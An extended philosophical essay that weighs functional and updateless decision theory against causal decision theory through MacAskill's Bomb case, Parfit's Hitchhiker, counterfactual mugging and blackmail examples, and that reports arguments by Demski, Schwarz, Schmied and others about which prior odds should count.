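Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, the earlier odds are irrelevant to her choice, because she is certain what each box will do. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the rarity of her situation doesn't matter, because one wrong answer is enough to refute a theory of rational choice.

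In the comments under his essay, he wrote that utilitarianism would be false if it gave the wrong answer about what to do in even one case, but that a story in which being a utilitarian turns out badly for someone does not refute it. Another commenter drew a similar distinction for decision theories. A theory that recommends a gamble has not failed just because the agent loses, but in Bomb the agent is not gambling, because she already knows that she will burn to death if she does what FDT recommends.

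Bentham's Bulldog also has an example in which the awful choice is not rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor then simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time, and she wakes you only if she expects you to do it.

An agent who would cut off her leg wakes up 999 times in 1,000, and one who would not wakes up once in 1,000. By the prior odds, being willing to cut off the leg is the better policy unless losing it is almost as bad as never waking. So thirty years later, a follower of FDT cuts off her leg, although she has long been awake and keeping it would not put her back to sleep. Nearly every agent with this policy wakes up and has to carry it out, so a defender of FDT can't reply that the situation hardly ever arises.

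Said Achmiz put the objection more bluntly in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, asking the follower of FDT, "if you're so rational, why are you dead?" Nobody has to obey a decision theory, he said, and she can just take Right. He joked that the real FDT might include an exception for when following it means burning to death. With that exception, she would pay $100 almost every time, but Achmiz would not think that a high price for her life.

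### A gambler, a passenger and a lottery ticket

Defenders of FDT often answer with an analogy. In his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour. She was right to make the bet, even if it looks foolish now that she knows the result. Vaniver, who worked at the same institute as Demski, compared MacAskill to someone who hears about a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding. Likewise, buying the $100 lottery ticket from the argument about rounding is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

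All three analogies rely on the sound rule that we should judge a decision by what the person knew when she made it. This is a good answer to Achmiz's question about why the rational agent is dead, because a good policy can kill someone unlucky enough, just as a sensible decision to fly can.

But the critics can accept this rule and apply it to the moment when the agent takes a box. The gambler has no decision left, because the dice have fallen. The passenger can't get off in mid-air. The lottery player doesn't know that her ticket will win, and one reader replied that if she did know, she should obviously buy it. The agent in Bomb, however, knows what is in the box and can still take Right. Achmiz dismissed Vaniver's comparison for this reason, saying that Bomb does not involve uncertainty at all.

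Suppose the passenger and the gambler also have a choice. The passenger sees flames from an engine while the plane is still at the gate with its door open. She should get off, even though the odds of a fire were tiny when she booked. If the casino lets the gambler cancel her losing bet for a small fee, she should cancel. FDT also recommends getting off and cancelling, because neither the engine fire nor the dice roll depended on a prediction of what either woman would do.

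The passenger's case needs such a prediction to be more like Bomb. Suppose the airline can predict what its passengers would do and gives a $100 discount only to those who would stay in their seats even if they saw a fire that was certain to kill them. If the chance of a fire is one in a billion and her death counts as a $10 million loss, the policy of staying gains $100 and has an expected loss of one cent. A passenger who follows FDT would then stay in her seat and burn. This advice is as hard to accept as taking Left, so completing the analogy does not make FDT's answer more attractive.

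The analogies therefore show that an agent who burns may have had a good policy, but not that she should still follow it when she has another option and can see that doing so will burn her.

### Vaniver's coin bet

Vaniver's comment also contains a better argument, in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor offers to bet $2 against your $1 on a fair coin flip. If you win, you can demand the $2 or let her keep it. If you lose, you can pay the $1 or refuse. She pays your winnings only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. Nothing else in your life depends on the bet.

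Suppose the predictor is right with probability a. An agent who would pay after losing wins half the time, and when she wins, she collects $2 if the predictor has judged her correctly. The other half of the time, she loses and pays $1. Her expected gain is a − 0.5 dollars. An agent who would back out collects $2 only when she wins and the predictor has misjudged her, so her expected gain is 1 − a dollars.

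| Predictor's accuracy | Expected gain if she would pay | Expected gain if she would back out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.50 | $0 |
| 99% | $0.49 | $0.01 |
| 75% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 50% | $0 | $0.50 |

Paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time. But once the coin has landed against her, the agent is certain that paying will cost her $1 and backing out nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out. If she always follows the principle and the predictor is reliable, she can hardly ever profit from a bet that is heavily in her favour.

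Nothing in this case is improbable, since half of the agents who would pay have to do so. Her policy affects what she receives if she wins, not her chance of losing, whereas in the Bomb problem the agent's policy affects the chance of a bomb. This is the other way that the best act under the prior odds can differ from the best act under the updated odds.

Most of us think that people should pay their gambling debts, which makes the example more persuasive than it should be. If the agent cares about keeping her word, her payoffs should reflect that, and paying may then be the better act even by MacAskill's principle. A fair test needs an agent who cares only about the money, and it is less obvious that she has any reason to hand over $1 after the coin has landed.

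### Parfit's Hitchhiker

More people find it natural to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Schmied's version, you are dying of thirst in the desert with no money on you. A near-perfect predictor finds you and will drive you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. He can't force you to pay. You are now in the city, standing in front of a cash machine.

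According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a follower of FDT pays the driver after being rescued. Followers of CDT and EDT do not, so a driver who predicts well leaves them in the desert. A causal decision theorist sees that paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist already knows that she is safe, so paying would give her no new evidence about whether the driver picked her up.

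If her death counts as a loss of $10 million and the driver is right 99% of the time, the expected losses are:

- Pay once safe: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $10 million = $100,990
- Keep the money: 0.99 × $10 million = $9.9 million

Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than 50.0025% of the time. The predictor in Bomb has to be far more accurate than that before Left is the better policy.

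Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying here too. In the city, the agent knows that she is safe, and that paying will cost her $1,000 while walking away will cost her nothing. Several commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raised this, and one concluded that the principle was unsound. Anyone who thinks it is still rational to pay the driver has to reject the principle and needs some other argument against taking Left.

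An ordinary driver would judge the hitchhiker by her face and manner, which complicates the case for FDT. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that FDT would then tell her not to pay, because the driver is not running her decision procedure and only notices signs that go with it. Another replied that one person may be a fairly good predictor of another who is trying to follow FDT. The example clearly supports FDT only if the driver's prediction depends on how she decides, as it does with the near-perfect predictor.

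### Has she received anything?

Achmiz did not think the hitchhiker's case was like Bomb. The driver has saved the hitchhiker's life and asks for something much smaller in return, whereas the agent in Bomb would give up her life and has received nothing for it. Heighn replied that in both cases the agent makes her sacrifice after the prediction, when it no longer affects whether she lives or dies.

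Heighn is right about the timing, but Achmiz has found a real difference between the two cases. The hitchhiker is better off for being someone who pays, while the agent who sees a bomb is worse off for being someone who takes Left, since a different policy would almost certainly have cost her only $100. Someone who wants to pay the driver and avoid the bomb could therefore compromise by making the sacrifice a policy requires only when she can see that having the policy has made her better off.

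This compromise handles the two cases as most people would like, but it has drawbacks in others. An agent who uses it would back out after losing Vaniver's coin bet, because by then her willingness to pay has brought her nothing. The predictor would foresee this and refuse to pay her when she won. She would also have to cut off her leg in the case of the long sleep, since she would never have woken up otherwise. That case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, except that she gives up a leg instead of money and the delay is longer. A critic who thinks it rational to pay the driver but mad to cut off the leg has to explain the difference.

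Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gave nuclear deterrence as an example. After a country has suffered an all-out nuclear attack, firing back may do it no good. If its leaders always do what is best in the situation they are in, they will not fire, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to hold back. As in the coin bet, the threat or promise is useful because of what it achieves when nobody has to carry it out. If deterrence fails, the leaders are like the agent looking at the bomb. Their willingness to retaliate has gained them nothing, and they can still choose whether to fire.

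### Can a good disposition lead to an irrational act?

Critics have a simple answer to all of these cases. They accept that a person is better off being someone who would pay the driver, but deny that this makes paying rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

In one of his blackmail examples, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and is considering demanding hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes the blackmail, his secret comes out and both of them suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so blackmailing him is worth her while. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. On this view, Donald would benefit from being irrational, but that doesn't make it rational for him to ruin himself once she has made her demand.

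Bentham's Bulldog gives the same verdict when the blackmailer is a reliable predictor who approaches only people who would pay him $100. He also thinks it is irrational to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker, although while you were still in the desert you would want to bind yourself to pay. When asked whether he would actually pay, he said he wasn't sure and that it would depend on his psychology.

One commenter under MacAskill's essay tried to recast Bomb as extortion. The predictor says there is a bomb in your house that will go off unless you send her $100, but she builds the bomb only if she expects you to pay. If you would refuse, she is almost certainly bluffing. Refusing sounds sensible in this version, and the payoffs are the same as in Bomb. But the commenter has changed what you know. Someone who receives the demand can hope there is no bomb, whereas the agent in Bomb can see one. If you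 went to the basement and found the bomb, refusing to pay would seem much less sensible.

Defenders of FDT object that it is odd to call a way of choosing rational if people who use it predictably end up with less. Schwarz replies that which way of choosing earns more depends on the world. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a demon has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Agents can take both boxes here too, so a causal decision theorist leaves with $1,001,000 and a follower of FDT with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this problem is any more far-fetched than the original.

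*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers that FDT loses only because the demon deceives the agent whose choice she tests into thinking that the problem is the ordinary one. If the agent knew that her answer might be used to fill the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, FDT would recommend taking both. For every trick that punishes followers of FDT, somebody can invent an equally artificial one that punishes followers of CDT. This reasonably defends FDT's record, but it doesn't address the distinction between a profitable disposition and a rational act. Schwarz could accept that FDT makes people richer in every fair problem and still say that the last person in the universe should take Right.

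The critics' position is consistent, but they can't present Guaranteed Payoffs as neutral. One commenter complained that the principle does little more than judge FDT by the standards of CDT. The principle requires an agent to ignore everything except the consequences of her act in the situation she knows she is in, and a follower of FDT rejects that requirement. Demski would accept a narrower version that applies only when there was no uncertainty in the prior either. MacAskill can't use this version, because Bomb depends on a predictor who might have been right.

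### Why count what did not happen?

Rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs does not by itself give the agent a reason to take Left. The only advantage of Left is that she saves $100 if the box is empty, and by the time she chooses, she knows that it is not. Defenders of FDT have given three reasons for counting the possibility of an empty box anyway.

One argument is that the agent should care about what happens to her in other possible worlds. Vaniver described the coin bet as a way to "transfer utility across worlds". The agent gives up $1 in half of the worlds to gain $2 in the other half. In Bomb, she would burn in one world so that nearly a trillion trillion other versions of her could each keep $100.

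Schmied points out that we have no reason to think these other versions of her exist. If they do, perhaps because the universe is vast enough, taking Left is a kind of sacrifice in which she gives up her life so that the others can save about 10<sup>26</sup> dollars in total. Even then, the sacrifice makes sense only if she cares about them nearly as much as about herself and thinks her choice matters to them, although it can't cause anything in their rooms. If they don't exist, nobody gets to keep the $100. MacAskill describes her as the last person in the universe, which makes the sacrifice especially hard to understand.

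In another post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied argues that defenders of FDT usually rely on claims like these without saying so. He is sympathetic to the claims but thinks they are the real source of disagreement between the two sides. He admits that an agent could care about alternate realities without believing they are real, but calls this a formal trick because he thinks nobody would care about something they didn't believe in at a gut level. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that such concern would be irrational.

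A second reason is loyalty to one's past self. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb as a story, the terrified agent reaches for the safe box but can't take it, because she would be betraying her past self. This explanation doesn't depend on other worlds, since her past self was real and would have wanted her to take Left. People sometimes get up early just because they decided to the night before. But a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* thought that such decisions, like one to wash the dishes later, are only recommendations that we can safely ignore when the time comes.

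If FDT's advice is right, the reason also can't always be loyalty to a past self, because some agents never had a plan. Schmied gives the example of an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it comes into existence, before it can commit to anything. Under FDT, the AI still shouldn't pay.

Other defenders deny that the agent needs any reason beyond the prior. In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Achmiz argued that maximising expected utility over all the possible situations is pointless once one of them has happened, because nothing the agent does can now serve that goal. Vladimir Nesov replied that for a follower of UDT it is the only goal, and that learning which situation she is in does not change it. He added that this makes her way of deciding stable, because she wants the same thing before the prediction and after seeing the bomb. Before the prediction, a causal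 decision theorist would bind herself to take Left if she could, but on seeing the bomb she would want to escape that commitment.

Someone who replied to Schmied compared this to poker. A good player sometimes decides at random whether to fold or raise, so that her opponents can't exploit her. If the dice tell her to fold, she folds, without imagining that she is helping versions of herself in other worlds. The comparison shows that people can follow a strategy without any unusual metaphysics, but it leaves out the difficult part of Bomb, which is that following the strategy kills the agent. A poker player whose strategy is in equilibrium with her opponents' loses nothing on average by following the dice, because all the moves she randomises between have the same expected value.

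Stability is an advantage, but it will not persuade someone who would rather change her mind than burn to death. A causal decision theorist can also explain why she counts only the situation she is in, since her act can affect no other. The defender who appeals to the prior has no comparable explanation. Vaniver admitted that the step from considering only the effects of an act to considering everything "does need justification", and found the existing case for it less compelling than he would like. If nothing further justifies the appeal to the prior, the verdict on Left also depends on which odds count as the prior, and MacAskill's agent could have started from more than one set.

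## Is the choice of starting odds principled or made to fit?

Demski answered the charge of "an unprincipled rejection" in the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He said that every decision problem needs a construction, a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole procedure. MacAskill's own story implies that Left could have been empty, so Demski thinks he is entitled to count that possibility.

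### Three ways to build the same room

An agent could come to face a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right in at least three ways. The predictor could work as she does in Bomb*. A lottery could put a bomb in Left once in a trillion trillion times, whatever the agent would do. Or the evaluation could have a late start, beginning only when the agent is already looking at the bomb, so that everything earlier is just history. If burning counts as a $10 million loss, the results are:

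| Construction | Chance of a bomb if she would take Left | Chance of a bomb if she would take Right | Expected loss from "Left if bomb" | Expected loss from "Right if bomb" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 10<sup>-24</sup> | almost 1 | 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars | almost $100 | Left |
| Lottery | 10<sup>-24</sup> | 10<sup>-24</sup> | 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars | 10<sup>-22</sup> dollars | Right |
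| Late start | 1 | 1 | $10 million | $100 | Right |

Savage's framework can't settle which construction to use, because the person who builds the model chooses its states.

The Monty Hall problem is a good precedent for asking how a scene came about. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant hoping for the car picks a door, and the host opens another and reveals a goat. If he knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, she wins two times in three by switching to the remaining door. If he chose between the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. She sees the same thing in both cases, so the scene alone isn't enough to work out the odds.

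But the contestant uses the host's procedure to work out where the car is likely to be now that she has seen a goat. She doesn't average over games in which he revealed the car. A critic can therefore agree with Demski that a decision problem needs a construction but deny that we should judge agents on all of that construction.

Judging agents over the whole procedure makes Left the right answer. Suppose a trillion trillion agents who would take Left on seeing a bomb go through the predictor's procedure, along with as many who would take Right. On average, one of the Left-takers burns, which counts as a loss of $10 million. Nearly all the Right-takers pay $100, for a total of about 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. The Left-takers therefore do far better on average across everyone who went through the procedure, but among those who saw a bomb, they lose $10 million each while the Right-takers lose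 $100 each. Demski and MacAskill could agree about all of these outcomes and still disagree about which average measures a good choice.

MacAskill could stipulate the late start, but FDT would then recommend Right too, and he would have no counterexample. One commenter favoured Left if the predictor had simulated the agent reading the note, but made an exception if the predictor had not simulated her and she knew that the prediction was "Right". The commenter compared the agent in that case to someone who wakes up in the middle of Parfit's Hitchhiker, after the driver has decided to save her.

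The late start is awkward for defenders too. Two agents could see the same bomb, hold the same beliefs about the predictor and have the same options, but have started from different odds. Under FDT, one should burn and the other should pay $100. Vaniver wrote that an FDT agent should do well from the "natural" starting point, rather than from every starting point, but he gave no general test for which one is natural.

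The story in Bomb favours Demski's choice. MacAskill supplied the predictor, the simulation and the failure rate, and none of them would matter with a late start. Demski therefore took the figure of 10<sup>-24</sup> from the story, but he chose to treat it as odds that the agent should still act on. She could instead treat it as part of an explanation of how the bomb got there. He acknowledged in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that people often describe a problem from the agent's present position and then extrapolate a prior from the description. He called this step "extremely important and worth studying".

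### If the predictor never errs

Some constructions can't produce the scene. If the failure rate is zero, the predictor always leaves Left empty for an agent who would take it on seeing a bomb, so no such agent ever sees one. "Left if bomb" is then the better policy however bad burning is, because it can't lead to burning. Even an agent who thinks burning is infinitely bad should adopt it, although she would take Right at any failure rate above zero.

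Demski considers it a merit if a theory can make a bad situation impossible. He cites *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Nate Soares and an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, so that it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them. Soares replied that all decisions involve such impossibilities, and that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". In a deterministic world, an agent considers several acts but can perform only one, so the others were never really possible. A predictor also has to imagine how the agent would respond in situations that may turn out to be impossible, and that response affects what the predictor does.

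He gave an example in which a causal decision theorist also makes a problem impossible. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she normally would, and she must then spend $1,000 on a hospital visit. She knows she will take the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. An evidential decision theorist reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit and was $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. A causal decision theorist takes the $100, because doing so can't cause a ray to hit her. She would therefore take it without being struck, which contradicts the setup, so nobody can put her in this problem as described.

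The example shows that supporters of FDT did not invent this way of escaping a problem. But the causal decision theorist escapes by taking the act that is best in her situation at the time, whereas a follower of FDT escapes Bomb by being willing to take the act that would be worst if she ever saw the bomb.

A commenter under MacAskill's essay extended Soares's idea to fallible predictors by saying that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes unlikely. The extension is smooth in terms of expected utility, since the expected loss from "Left if bomb" shrinks to zero as the failure rate does. But the critics see a sharp difference between a failure rate of zero and one of 10<sup>-24</sup>. Nobody who would take Left ever burns if the predictor is perfect, but somebody can with MacAskill's predictor, and the critics' objection is about what that person should do.

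### Losing a fair coin toss

If Demski's weighting only served to dismiss improbable disasters, it should make no difference when the bad outcome is common. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega asks for the $100, and you will never meet it again.

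Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that you should refuse under causal and evidential decision theory but pay under UDT. The losing branch has a probability of one half, so a follower of UDT can't dismiss it as improbable. She pays because her response to tails determines what she would have received after heads.

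The case resembles Vaniver's coin bet, but here you never agreed to play. Nesov stipulated that you first hear of the game after the toss, so you never knew about the offer while thinking heads and tails equally likely. The prior in this problem is the one you would have had if somebody had told you earlier. Nesov also asked readers to assume that the coin was practically bound to land tails, so hardly any other versions of you collect the $10,000.

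A commenter suggested a more familiar version, in which a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has only two left when its van reaches your house. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Two readers said they would pay him back, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others objected that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he hadn't made the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky similarly observed that most people say they would pay Omega if it is a regular part of their world and often makes such offers. But in that case they may have ordinary causal reasons to pay, such as the hope of a better result next time.

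### Prior odds as of when?

If an agent can be bound by odds she never held, defenders need a way to choose those odds. One suggestion is to ask what she would have committed to, which requires finding a time when she could have made the commitment. In the exchange on MIRI's website, Soares says even a causal decision theorist should commit now to following FDT in all problems that begin in her future.

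This argument may not cover Bomb. MacAskill's predictor is long dead and simulated the agent before dying. If the agent committed after the simulation, the problem had already begun, and her commitment came too late to affect the prediction. Soares says he has made stronger commitments, which also cover problems that had already begun, but admits that no argument could persuade a true causal decision theorist to do the same.

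Soares goes further because of another case. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million, but she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. If the system follows CDT, it pays, even if it could have modified itself after she took the copy. Soares thinks this result is bad enough to count against CDT. He may be right, but his evidence is a strong intuition about an unusual case, which is also what MacAskill offers against FDT.

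The agent could also start from before she has heard of any predictor, when she might give a small chance q to meeting the one in Bomb. Since q multiplies both sides of the calculation, it makes no difference by itself. But she should also consider a rival who pays $100 to anyone who would take Right on seeing a bomb. If she gives a chance m to meeting the rival, Left saves her about q × $100 and Right earns her m × $100, so Left is better only if she thinks the predictor is more likely than the rival.

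Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a similar rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one of the two. With Nesov's payoffs, she should plan to pay Omega only if her chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. Most of us would stop worrying about No-mega once Omega had arrived. But a follower of UDT still gives No-mega its original weight, because she does not update.

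To show how far this problem goes, Demski imagined an agent whose prior gave her a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward people whose policy is to update on what they learn. She turns out to live on Earth. If the lizards' reward would have been larger than what she could expect from Omega, UDT requires her to refuse Omega, even though she now knows that there are no lizards.

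Wei Dai objected that any Bayesian agent can have a foolish prior. Someone who starts out convinced that God will reward her after death for not eating apples may never eat one. Demski replied that an agent who updates can at least lower the probability of such ideas as evidence comes in, whereas under UDT only their original probability matters. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page Demski last edited in May 2026, states that UDT works well in well-defined problems with a high prior probability but "in some senses, does not learn".

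The usual calculation for Bomb therefore starts at a convenient time, after the agent has learned about the predictor and forgotten the lizards but before she has seen the bomb.

In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a commenter proposed that an agent should update on what she works out by reasoning but not on what she observes. This rule might justify a starting point. She observes the bomb, so she would not update on it and would still take Left. But she also learned about the predictor by observation, so the rule takes her back to before she knew anything, when the lizards still count. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates reasoning from observation. He also thought that no rule independent of an agent's particular beliefs could settle which information her acts should depend on.

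### Changing the prior without updating on the bomb

Other researchers have looked for a compromise in which an agent can correct a bad prior without updating on everything. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent who discovers a possibility she had never thought of. In its example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her perfectly, and each can dare or swerve. Alice loses 10 points if both dare and crash, and 1 point if only she swerves. She plans to dare even if the other driver dares, expecting him to foresee this and swerve, so that she loses nothing.

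The other driver dares anyway. Alice now realises that some drivers might be crazy and dare whatever she does. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this idea and follows her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, had she thought of them. Daring has an expected loss of 10 times that probability, so she swerves if it is above one in ten. She has added a possibility to her prior without using the other driver's behaviour as evidence for it.

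If Alice is open-minded, a driver who isn't crazy can exploit this by daring on purpose, so that she starts thinking about crazy drivers and swerves. Macé and colleagues accept this risk because they think it is worse for her to stay committed to a prior that leaves out something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, they describe the choice as one between the priors of her less aware self and the priors she should have had, but they leave open how to decide what she should have had.

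In Bomb, an agent who had never considered a hoax could change her starting odds in this way. But an agent who knew from the start that the predictor might err does not discover a new possibility when she sees the bomb. If she is open-minded in this sense, she still takes Left.

Demski's proposals would allow larger changes. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Omega says it would have brought $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. A follower of UDT pays every time, but Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He considers a principle called Eventual Learning, under which an agent acts on an old prior for a while but eventually updates on each fact, so she would stop paying. He doesn't fully endorse the principle, and uses it mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn.

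He also considers treating the prior as a bargain between the possible outcomes. Suppose Omega will ask five times and the agent starts with $500. If she maximises the product of her final wealth after heads and her final wealth after tails, she pays twice and ends with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails. Paying five times would leave her with $50,500 after heads and nothing after tails. In a bargain like this, even a fair coin need not give each side a weight of one half.

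If defenders can adjust the weights like this, they need a standard for which weights are correct. Demski suggests that a coin is fair if its toss fits naturally into a series that comes up heads about half the time, with no pattern the agent could exploit. This standard works for coins but would be hard to apply to Bomb, because nobody could observe enough predictions to establish a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion.

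### Was the rule made to fit the case?

We can check whether the weighting is an excuse by asking whether its supporters stated it before they needed it, whether anything else supports it, and whether they still follow it when it works against them.

The weighting is clearly older than Bomb, since Nesov's problem and Wei Dai's first version of UDT both date from 2009, ten years earlier. MacAskill quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper in which their agent imagines worlds where she would have observed something else, even if she does badly in the world she actually observes as a result. But he found it "striking" that the paper never mentions expected utility by the prior as its standard for success. Demski answered that the paper had concentrated on difficult cases where that standard becomes unclear. Demski set out the rule about constructions only in his reply to MacAskill,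 so that defence of the weighting is not clearly older than Bomb.

The choice of starting odds has some independent support. According to Schmied, the academic theory closest to FDT is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. A commenter on Nesov's post also mentioned someone called Korff, who had come up with counterfactual mugging separately.

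The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma supports paying Omega without requiring anyone to accept a loss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while someone who cares only about the result she sees keeps her $100 and receives nothing. *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this to question the principle that every alternative an agent considers must include the facts she already knows. Under that principle, an agent who sees heads should consider only worlds where the coin landed heads, which leaves open how she should treat what she would have done after tails.

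This gives FDT only limited support. An agent who takes into account how the coin landed might still pay, because she assumes that she would make the same choice after heads as after tails. Paying also leaves her better off whatever happens, which is not true of taking Left in front of a bomb.

A commenter under MacAskill's essay gave a more ordinary example. A person who cares about honesty might refuse to answer questions about crimes even when she is innocent, so that refusing would not give her away if she were guilty. She makes herself worse off in one situation to help herself in another. But because she might be guilty of something later, a causal decision theorist could also see a reason to refuse.

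The clearest evidence that the choice of starting odds is not just an excuse is that following UDT costs people money. On average, it tells them to hand over $100 half the time they meet Omega, and to keep paying every week if Omega keeps asking about the same coin. Demski looked for ways to limit the weekly payments, which could suggest that he changes the theory when its advice becomes too unpleasant. But Eventual Learning would not save an agent who has only just seen the bomb. If she waited until she had updated on it, she would pay the $100 to take Right, so her old prior gives her a reason to take Left before then.

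None of this will persuade someone who thinks that paying Omega is itself a mistake. Such a critic will see the coin toss as a second counterexample, and will think that paying $100 for nothing and choosing to burn to death are wrong for the same reason.

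## Are the two sides judging different things?

MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog ask whether it is rational to take a box with a bomb in it. Demski asks which policy has the highest expected utility by the prior odds. If these are separate questions, both sides could be right: it might be better to be someone who takes Left, even though taking Left is irrational. People on both sides have suggested something like this. But the agent can take only one box, so she still needs to know which answer to act on.

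### Criteria and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes a choice right, while a decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose. For example, a utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more of it by keeping promises and almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each act.

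MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as criteria that apply directly to acts, but he found that the case for FDT rests mostly on how well people do over their lives if they follow it. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill takes this as an argument about which procedure is best. A procedure judges acts only indirectly, by whether they conform to it, so on his reading FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT.

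He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. The procedure he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other procedure. Nobody can calculate expected utilities all day, so the best procedure for a human is a messy collection of rules of thumb.

Demski replied that we can assess something narrower than a whole procedure, such as what the agent's algorithm should output when she sees a bomb. Her limited brainpower then matters much less, because she doesn't have to use FDT for all her decisions.

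### Ranking acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill prefers a theory he calls global CDT, which uses causal expected utility to rank acts, characters, rules and anything else we might assess. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Under global CDT, betrayal is the right act, but it may still be better to be a cooperative person, because other people can often recognise cooperators and give them more opportunities. He thinks we can treat blackmail and Parfit's Hitchhiker the same way.

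Demski, unlike MacAskill, applies global CDT to Bomb. He argues that the theory ranks "Left" as the best output for an algorithm facing the problem, to the extent that changing the output also changes what the predictor's copy does. The agent should then be disposed to take Left, even though taking it would be irrational.

This depends on when she acquires the disposition. If she already has it when the predictor simulates her, it almost certainly causes the predictor to leave the box empty, which saves her $100. If she acquires it later, it can't affect the box. Once she has seen the bomb, being disposed to take Left has a causal expected value of −D, compared with −$100 for being disposed to take Right. So when MacAskill's story begins, global CDT recommends both taking Right and being disposed to take Right.

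Schmied makes a similar objection using counterfactual mugging. Suppose the coin was always going to land tails, and the agent knows that it did. A disposition to pay can no longer win her anything, so global CDT gives her no reason to have one.

Even an agent who acquires the disposition in time can't act on both rankings. Suppose she has always intended to take Left, but on seeing the bomb she decides that the intention has served its purpose and takes Right. Then she was never disposed to take Left, and a good predictor would have foreseen this and planted the bomb. To benefit from the disposition, she has to be unable or unwilling to do what she thinks is rational when the time comes. MacAskill accepts this and says the act is irrational but results from a disposition that it is rational to have.

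*coherent care*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between using decision theory to give advice and using it to design agents. An adviser beside the agent in Bomb would tell her to take Right, but someone designing her before the simulation would make her take Left. The post argues that a decision problem includes more than the moment of decision, which fits Demski's demand for a construction.

### What Schwarz accepts and what he denies

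Schwarz took much the same position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a year before MacAskill. He accepts that a disposition to refuse blackmailers can be worth having. In a reply to a commenter, he also accepts that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better, on average across a population, than purely selfish followers of CDT. But he denies that this makes their acts rational.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since they can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement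 from neutral premises.

This is Bomb with different stakes, and the same calculation applies. If ruin counts as a loss of $1 million and the blackmailer wrongly approaches one refuser in a trillion, the expected loss from refusing is a ten-thousandth of a cent. The expected loss from paying is almost $1 if the blackmailer reliably approaches people who pay.

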